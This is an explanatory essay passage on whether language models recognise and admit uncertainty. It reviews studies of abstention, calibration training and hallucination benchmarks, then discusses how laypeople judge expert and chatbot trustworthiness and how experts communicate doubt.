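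Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain from answering. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose one, and the researchers used its answer probabilities to measure its confidence. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o was more likely to abstain on questions where its confidence had been lower. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant information, or the question's wording and topic. Three other models showed the same pattern.

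GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very well, however. When it had to answer, it got 637 questions right. When it could decline, it answered 434 and got 300 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. If it would otherwise have kept its first answers, it withheld about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for how well its answer probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. With a ranking that good, it could have chosen 434 answers with no more than about 80 errors, but it made 134.

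The researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to test whether its confidence affects how often it abstains. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and on 25 where it favoured an answer only weakly. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it processed new questions. Shifting the activity towards high confidence cut abstention to 7%, while shifting it towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%.

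This shows that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but the evidence that the signal represents confidence is weaker. Kumaran and colleagues chose the contrasting questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so some of the effect on abstention came from that choice. The signal was also only weakly related to accuracy. Pushing Gemma towards high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59% to 54%. Gemma's answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62.

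*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes internal features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer. These features are active by default, but a familiar name activates other features that switch them off. The model could say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

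This mechanism would explain why a model invents facts about people it has heard of but knows little about. A well-known medicine could cause the same problem if its name switches off the default refusal even though the model never learned about this particular interaction. The Anthropic study examined a few prompts in one old model, so newer models may work differently.

### Asking a model to admit doubt

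The easiest way to get a model to abstain more often is to ask it to. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 53% to 22%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

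Zong and colleagues also required a best guess after each abstention to see what the model had withheld. With the plain instruction, GPT-5-mini withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. They then tried a longer prompt with an instruction to state confidence, five principles about honesty and responsibility, and payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions and withheld 64% of its wrong answers but only 19% of its right ones.

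Each part of the prompt affected the results. Without the request for a confidence figure, GPT-5-mini answered only 25% of the questions. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and its error rate rose from 36% to 43%.

But the model was not using the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Under those payoffs, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 70% likely to be right, yet only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right. In another test, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have limited GPT-5-mini to answers it was more than 99% sure of, but its error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the error rate to about 29%, although at that reward the model should always have abstained.

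### Is it uncertainty or the wording of the prompt?

These results raise the possibility that models abstain because a prompt invites it, regardless of what they know. Moon tested this with 12 versions of four small open models. Each prompt included the rule from Kalai and colleagues, with its threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention at a threshold of 75% from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

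Other changes in wording also had large effects. The abstention rate was 24% when the same rule was stated as a points penalty, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases, and 55% when abstaining was allowed but no threshold was given. One version of the OLMo 3 model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

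The models might have failed only because they lacked the probability that their answers were right. Moon therefore tested them with prompts that gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models scored 0.037 on average, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

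Moon, an independent researcher, got the main results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), far smaller than the leading ones. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion, also barely responded to the threshold once the prompt named abstention as an option. Larger models tested by Kalai and colleagues and by Kumaran and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, though they were far from exact. Moon calculates from Kumaran and colleagues' results that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt.

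The wording of a prompt has a large effect on how often a model abstains. Which questions the model chooses to answer is better evidence of real uncertainty. With the "I abstain" line, the models in Moon's study answered only 7% to 9% of the questions but got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. GPT-5-mini likewise got only 9% right on questions it had first declined to answer. A model may say "I don't know" more often simply because a prompt encourages it, so a rise in abstention should reassure a user only if the remaining answers are also more accurate.

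A model could choose well when to abstain by recognising questions that are hard for everyone, without detecting gaps in its own knowledge. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain, and the model's choices were no better than a rule based on how often other models got each question right. Such abstention would still help the man if his question is generally difficult, but not if most models know the answer and his chatbot is wrong.

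### Answer probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested four models and confirmed in each the earlier finding that internal confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence. They measured internal confidence by answer probabilities, and stated confidence by asking each model, in a separate step, to rate its own answer on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The two measures were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), but each helped to predict when a model would abstain. The internal activity of Gemma 3 27B contained information about both, which suggests that neither measure captures everything the model could use.

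Stated confidence did better than answer probabilities in one of Zong and colleagues' comparisons. Of the 45% of Llama 3 8B's answers with the highest stated confidence, 57% were wrong, compared with 60% when they selected answers by probability. The format of the questions may explain the difference. The probability of a multiple-choice answer, which is a single number, depends mainly on the model's choice, while that of a written answer also depends on which of several possible wordings the model uses.

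A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is too high. GPT-5-mini got 53% of its PopQA answers wrong overall, but only 32% wrong among the 56% of answers it said it was most confident in. A user can ask for a percentage with each answer and check the least confident answers first, without taking the percentages literally.

A user can compare repeated answers without access to the model's internals and without trusting its description of itself. This takes at least twice as much computation as a single answer, and it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. None of these studies compares all three signals on the same models and questions, so there is no firm general ranking. Developers can combine all three, but an ordinary chatbot user can usually get only the model's description of its own confidence and repeated answers.

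### Training models to express doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a probability p after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is the negative Brier score plus one point for each right answer. The model therefore gains nothing by overstating its confidence, and it still earns more reward by getting more answers right.

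In the researchers' tests, the method cut expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had also learned to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

Moon tried to train OLMo 3 to state its confidence, with less success. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers, which is no more help in finding errors than Rosa's constant "80%". The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

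Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning, so that another program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. Training rewarded right answers without the marker most and wrong answers without it least. A detector then used the model's internal activity around the marker to decide whether to search. It triggered searches for 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, up from 15% before training, and 83% of its searches were for such answers. Across six sets of questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Part of this gain probably came from formatting, since the share of replies with a proper final answer also rose, from 59% to almost 100%.

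Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to filter its answers. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use questions with known answers to set an uncertainty threshold, and the program shows only answers that fall below it. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 such questions right, and a developer wants it to answer about half of all future questions. The program sets the threshold so that 500 of the 1,000 answers fall below it. If 420 of those 500 are right, then about 84% of the answers it shows in future should be right.

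The calculation assumes that future questions will be like the test questions and that accuracy on the test questions is the model's true accuracy, which a small sample can only approximate. Across six sets of questions, the answers given by the best version of the method were right 75% of the time, which is only break-even for a user with L = 3.

A separate program that used P(True) did well when Moon set it up with questions like those in the test. But when Moon set it up on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it did worse than declining every question would have. A hospital that uses such a program should therefore recheck the threshold whenever its patients' questions change.

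### Results for recent models

The most widely cited current figures come from a test described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including health and law. Artificial Analysis, which runs it, reports accuracy as the share of all questions a model gets right. Its "hallucination rate" has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

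The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how many of its answers are wrong. In an April 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong, so about 39% of its answers were wrong, which is still a serious problem.

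The hallucination rate can make a source look worse or better than it is. A source that answers 90 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 90%, although 91% of its answers are right. A source that declines every question has a rate of 0%. In a later ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Anyone using the rate to choose a source also needs to check the source's accuracy.

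The company's overall index for the test avoids this problem by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is the same as setting L at 1. When the test came out, even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Anthropic's models did well because of their low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly because of their high accuracy.

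There are signs of a large improvement since then. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that an unreleased Google model has the lowest hallucination rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. If Voss's figures are correct, at least 95% of the answers the model gives are right, which would be good enough for a user with L = 9. But the figures come from a single news article about a model the public can't yet use, and they aren't directly comparable with the April results because the test has been revised.

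Short factual answers are also easier to mark than the long answers people often want. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. It has 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 38% of cases with search. Newer models have since replaced both.

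Web search was better at preventing invented sources than false claims about real ones. Without search, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's references on the research questions failed a check for whether the source existed, and 84% failed a check for whether it supported the claim. With search, those shares fell to 7% and 29.5%. If a chatbot gives the man a link about his two medicines, he should open it and check whether the page says he can take them together.

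## Judging a source whose record you cannot see

Suppose the pharmacist tells the man that he can take both medicines, and the chatbot tells him that he can't. He has no test results for either, and he can't learn pharmacology before his next dose. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to believe one expert over another. Socrates had already wondered, in Plato's *Charmides*, whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

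The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson can still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He lists five kinds of evidence that could provide such support: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests, and their past records.

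### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Arguments rarely help a layperson directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it, and most of what the pharmacist could say about enzymes is esoteric for the man. But if she answers every objection to her view, and her opponents don't answer her objections to theirs, he has some reason to think she knows more than they do. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. They are weaker still from a chatbot, which replies quickly and fluently whether it is right or wrong.

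The man learns what other experts think of a source mostly from its credentials. The pharmacist's licence means that examiners once judged that she knew the basic facts and methods of her field. A chatbot has no licence, and published test scores are the nearest substitute.

An outsider can often discover a source's interests more easily than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to spot, because the other experts he might ask will have it too.

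Goldman thinks that a source's past record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it afterwards, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and open to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who couldn't diagnose his car's fault can see that it starts after a mechanic's repair. Once he knows that the mechanic is good, he also has some reason to trust the people she trained and the colleagues she recommends. Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom get such records when they need them. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

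### Counting the experts who agree

The number of experts on each side is tempting evidence because it is easy to find. Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is worth anything. Let H be the claim that the man can take both medicines. If pharmacist X asserts H, and pharmacist Y then agrees, Y's agreement should multiply the man's odds on H by

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is false).

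If Y repeats whatever X says, she is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so her agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if she might have caught a mistake by X.

Suppose the man starts at even odds, and each pharmacist is right 80% of the time. One "yes" raises his odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second "yes" raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, if the second pharmacist's errors are independent of the first's. If the second pharmacist only read out the first one's note, he is still at 80%. A "yes" from each of two chatbots that learned from much the same web pages would probably put him somewhere in between.

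Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might add evidence in at least one way. If Y could have followed any of twenty colleagues and picked X because X is usually right, her choice is evidence that X is reliable, though it adds little for someone who already knows how reliable X is.

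### Does a layperson need expertise to use the evidence?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use Goldman's kinds of evidence and often gain knowledge by doing so. But he argues that this evidence only lets them extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. It can't help someone who has no idea whom to trust, or who trusts the wrong people, because they would need expertise they lack to use it well.

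Levy finds the quality of a source's arguments the easiest test of expertise to reject, because he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. To rely on agreement among experts, which seems more solid, a layperson has to judge whether their opinions are independent enough. Scientists constantly depend on one another, with good reason. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. The right amount of deference varies by field, and only people inside a field can tell when there is too much. People who reject climate science exploit this difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. Levy compares a layperson who rules on that charge to a scientist who speaks confidently outside her own field. He would stop looking for a test that any layperson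 can apply and try to improve people's trust instead.

This objection is most serious where one side has its own apparent experts, as in the dispute over climate change. The man's question about two common medicines has no organised opposition, but the pharmacist's licence still reassures him only because he already trusts the body that issued it, which is Levy's point. Past records are easier to check in some fields than in others. Anyone can see that a car starts, but a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and the man would need many cases and a comparison group to know whether the treatment worked. Goldman's evidence is therefore most useful to people who already have a few sources they can rely on.

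### Why an admission of ignorance can raise trust

The man can also notice whether a source ever admits that it doesn't know, which isn't on Goldman's list. Suppose he thinks a source is equally likely to be candid or a bluffer. A candid source answers 70% of ordinary questions and gets 95% of those answers right, while a bluffer answers all of them and gets 70% right. He then asks something nobody can answer, such as whether he will be the one patient in 200 who bleeds. A candid source admits ignorance 90% of the time, and a bluffer 10%.

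If the source admits it, the odds that it is candid rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the probability is 90%. To find the chance that its next answer will be right, he also has to allow for the fact that a candid source answers fewer questions. Before the admission, the chance that an answer is right is

(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 80%.

After the admission, it is

(0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 92%.

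The same method gives the effect of other things he might observe.

| What the man observes | Probability that the source is candid | Chance that its next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% |
| It admits that it can't answer the impossible question | 90% | 92% |
| It answers the impossible question | 10% | 72% |
| It attaches the same disclaimer to every answer | 50% | 80% |
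| It answers an ordinary question correctly | 49% | 80% |
| It answers an ordinary question wrongly | 10% | 72% |

An 80% chance is above his threshold if L is 3 (75%), but below it if L is 9 (90%). One admission raises the chance above 90%, and one bluff lowers it below 75%.

A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help distinguish a candid source from a bluffer, because both can add it just as easily. A single right answer is almost as uninformative, since both give plenty of them. An admission of ignorance is informative only to the extent that bluffers fail to make it. If developers taught a bluffing chatbot to admit ignorance on 60% of impossible questions, an admission would raise the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 83%.

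The calculation also assumes that a candid source is competent. Suppose there is a third type of source, equally common, that admits ignorance as readily as the candid source and answers as many questions, but gets only half of its answers right. An admission then only raises the chance that the next answer is right from 71% to 72%, because it makes this third type more likely too. The pharmacist's "I don't know" is a better reason to trust her next answer than a stranger's would be, because her licence makes it unlikely that she is the third type. Her admission is then evidence that she is candid rather than a bluffer.

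If other models treat unfamiliar names as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, a chatbot that admits it has never heard of a made-up medicine might still make up an answer about a well-known one. The man would therefore learn more from an impossible question about a well-known medicine, such as asking for the results of a trial he has invented.

### How people judge a confident source

Many people do nearly the opposite of what this calculation recommends. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that various shares would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser who gave extreme probabilities, and to think he knew more, even when another adviser's more moderate probabilities were better calibrated. Price and Stone call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

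The heuristic is reasonable for choosing among answers from one source with good discrimination, but not for comparing two sources, because one may simply use bigger numbers.

Confident witnesses normally seem more credible than hesitant ones, but listeners can correct this mistake when they see an error. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), by Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people judged the credibility of witnesses. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been sure of the detail she got wrong, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible. This is sensible because a witness who was unsure about the detail she got wrong has shown that her doubts are informative. In the table above, too, one wrong answer given without any sign of doubt does as much harm as bluffing on the impossible question.

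*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports two studies of how an adviser's confidence affects his credibility. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. An adviser's "I'm certain" is cheap talk unless somebody checks whether he is right. In the first study, participants could see how accurate the advisers were. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate got low credibility ratings. In the second study, participants either had to pay for information about accuracy or couldn't get it, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying his record.

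So people checked least when a bluffer would most want to avoid being checked. The man at the pharmacy counter is in the same position as the participants in the second study.

An AI system is still hard to judge when it gives its confidence as a number. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants with an overconfident or underconfident system thought its confidence was appropriate. Only 29% of those with an underconfident system noticed that it was underconfident. People with an overconfident system wrongly relied on it more often than people with a well-calibrated one (41% against 28%), and its advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated system.

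### The same answer from a machine

People may also attribute confidence to a source that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 506 participants in total. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two speckled images contained a faint striped pattern. They saw each choice and how long it took, then rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and response times, but participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46.

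The difference remained when the two agents differed only in their labels, "another participant" or "computer algorithm" (57 for the algorithm, 48 for the person). It was smaller when the questions were about which of two countries had more people (63 for the algorithm, 59 for the person). In another experiment, participants chose first and could change their answer after getting advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, the odds that they changed it were about four times as high if the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person.

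Colombatto and Fleming attribute the effect to what people already believe about accuracy. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well, the human and the algorithm got similar ratings overall. The final experiment tested this explanation by first showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then saw both perform equally well, and rated the one with the better past record as more confident, at 59 against 55.

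That experiment shows that beliefs about accuracy can cause the effect, but they may not explain all of it. A gap of 25 percentage points in past accuracy moved the ratings by only 4 points, about half the difference between the robot and the person. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see machines as confident may also contribute, since people didn't rate the humans as more confident even on emotions. The gap in ratings narrowed as participants watched more choices but didn't disappear.

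Participants also took fast answers as a sign of confidence. This often works with people, because a person who hesitates is often unsure. But a chatbot's speed may depend on the length of its answer and how busy its servers are. The experiments used robots and simple algorithms, which gave no reasons and expressed no doubt, so the size of the effect may differ for a chatbot that writes in full sentences.

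Advice can also change the listener's confidence in himself. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one study, they randomly gave some of the 300 participants a plan written by an AI system, with an important step deliberately removed. Those who saw the plan ended up more confident in both the system and themselves. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they often failed to notice what was missing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes another randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after they stopped using a confident system.

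### Losing one's own "I don't know"

A listener who feels more certain may stop admitting his own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

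In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored copies of its wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is the same as setting L at 1. The table gives percentages of all questions, first for people without AI advice and then for people with it.

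| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

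(Only participants with money at stake saw the reminders.)

The researchers asked about confidence in only one of these experiments. When no money was at stake, people who could consult the model got far fewer answers right than people working alone, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those working alone.

When money was at stake, people with access to the model consulted it less often and gave more right answers, and in the two experiments with reminders they also declined to answer more often. But they still declined far less often than people working alone. In the first experiment with reminders, the rates in the table imply that people who could consult the model lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's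 willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this.

The researchers argue that the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes a little too far, because people can act only on what they believe about a tool, and the participants may have believed from experience that chatbots usually get such questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered most of the six questions correctly. Someone whose source is usually correct is right to say "I don't know" less often. The experiments don't show whether people with such a source would still decline to answer too rarely.

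The fall in right answers is harder to excuse. People with the model answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The experiments can't show whether this is specific to AI, since none included a human adviser who gave the same wrong answers. Valerio Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only part of the way towards another person's opinion, but that comparison relies on other research. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and the experiments didn't test whether warnings or links to sources would help.

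### Checks a listener can make

Before he asks anyone, the man can write down what he thinks the answer is and how sure he is, even if that is "no idea". Afterwards, he can compare this with how he feels. If he has gone from "no idea" to certain, he should be able to name what persuaded him. A reason he can check, such as a warning on a particular page, is worth more than how good the answer sounded. This habit takes a minute, though none of the experiments above tested it.

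The leaflet that came with his old medicine may list the new one among the medicines to avoid, which would give him an answer that depends on neither source. If it doesn't, he can still test the chatbot by asking about a few medicines that are on the list. Right answers would be weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable, because its developers may have trained it on that leaflet. A confident wrong answer would be a good reason to stop using the chatbot for this purpose.

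He can ask both sources a question that has no answer. The pharmacist deserves an honest question, such as "Will I have a bad reaction?", but he can ask the chatbot about the invented trial. He should check whether each source answers its question differently from ordinary ones.

When he wants a second opinion, he should ask where it comes from. If the pharmacist looks up the combination in a database, her answer is a better check on the chatbot than a second chatbot's, but if she types his question into the same chatbot, she adds nothing unless she also checks the reply. He can also ask whether anyone gains from a "yes", for instance by selling him the second medicine.

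He may do all of this and still not know who is right. The pharmacist and the chatbot might both pass his tests but disagree, in which case he can ring his doctor before he takes the second medicine.

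## How human experts should tell people what they are unsure of

A pharmacist thinks a man can take his two medicines together, but she isn't certain, and there is a queue. She could keep her doubt to herself. If she mentions it, she has to decide whether to express it in words or numbers, make clear which part of her answer is doubtful, and tell him what to do next.

### Does admitting doubt cost an expert trust?

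*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors are reluctant to tell patients that evidence is uncertain because they fear confusing them, and that journalists regularly leave scientific uncertainty out of their stories. The researchers ran four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, to measure whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, and by how much.

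In the first experiment, everyone read a short text containing an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a vague statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. The table pools the four experiments and shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone.

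| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, these effect sizes mean that a randomly chosen person who read the vague statement has about a 35% chance of trusting the number more than a randomly chosen person who saw only the estimate does. The chance is 46% for someone who saw a range instead of the vague statement. It would be 50% if the statement or range had no effect.

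People should trust a number a little less when they learn that it is uncertain. An honest expert has more reason to worry about trust in the source, and giving a range had almost no effect on that trust. The researchers also tested ranges on the *BBC News* website, with 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range around the headline rate thought the rate less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. No version of the article described the uncertainty vaguely, so the test supports only the result for ranges.

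Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They used the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19, estimated at 17% with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range had no clear effect on trust in the source, but the vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. In their second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, neither lowered trust. But they cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Being open about uncertainty didn't raise trust in either of their own studies, although it has in some research on earthquakes and climate.

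Ranges may reduce trust only slightly, partly because readers take little notice of them. In the UK study, people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who didn't see one. In one of the earlier experiments, people found the number about equally uncertain whether the range was half or twice its original width. A pharmacist who gives a range without explaining it may therefore keep the man's trust but fail to convey her doubt. Hedging with a single word is no better, since adding "estimated" to a figure didn't make it seem less certain.

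### Patients and humble experts

Patients may react differently to doubt about their own treatment. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which women saw a graph of how far breast screening reduces deaths, with a confidence interval around the estimate. The interval confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups were more accepting of the interval and generally wanted patients to see it. The groups were small and discussed a technical graph, so they are weak evidence of how patients would react to a doctor who explains the same doubt in ordinary words. Wording can also reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite research in which people had less trust in a communicator who was "not exactly sure" how effective a flu vaccine would be.

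The effect of admitting a limit may also depend on what the listener already thinks of the expert. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, covers many studies of leaders and their staff and a few that are closer to the pharmacist's situation. One is about whether intellectual humility is linked to vaccine uptake through trust. Another is about how asking questions affects trust in the person who asks, depending on whether others already doubted their competence or humility. Neither study tested pharmacists, whose licence is already evidence of their competence.

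### The case for sounding sure

Average ratings of trust can hide the people who trust an expert less after hearing about uncertainty. The review of uncertainty communication describes a study in which a government agency gave a range for an environmental health risk. About a third of participants thought this made the government seem less competent, and about 40% didn't think it was telling the truth. A later paper, which included a reanalysis of this work, found that between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An agency that needs nearly everyone to follow its advice can't ignore the people who react badly, even if they are a minority.

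An expert who admits doubt may also lose clients to a rival who doesn't. The trust experiments can't rule this out, because each participant read only one version of a text and couldn't switch to a more confident source. Many listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so some customers would probably prefer a chatbot's "yes, that's fine" to a pharmacist's "probably". A good track record could protect the pharmacist, but few customers can see it, so the objection is still serious.

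Other people can use an expert's doubt to delay action. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, observe that some critics of climate science use its uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss the findings altogether. In one of the trust experiments, which used migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration reacted to the caveats much as people with positive attitudes did. This offers only limited reassurance, because nobody in that experiment was trying to exploit the caveats.

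An expert can make doubt harder to exploit by explaining what it means for the decision. If the man needs to be 90% sure that the combination is safe, a 15% chance of harm is reason not to take it. Someone who says "the harm isn't proven, so carry on" is using the wrong threshold, and the pharmacist can point this out without pretending to be certain of the harm.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members what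 they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the wording.

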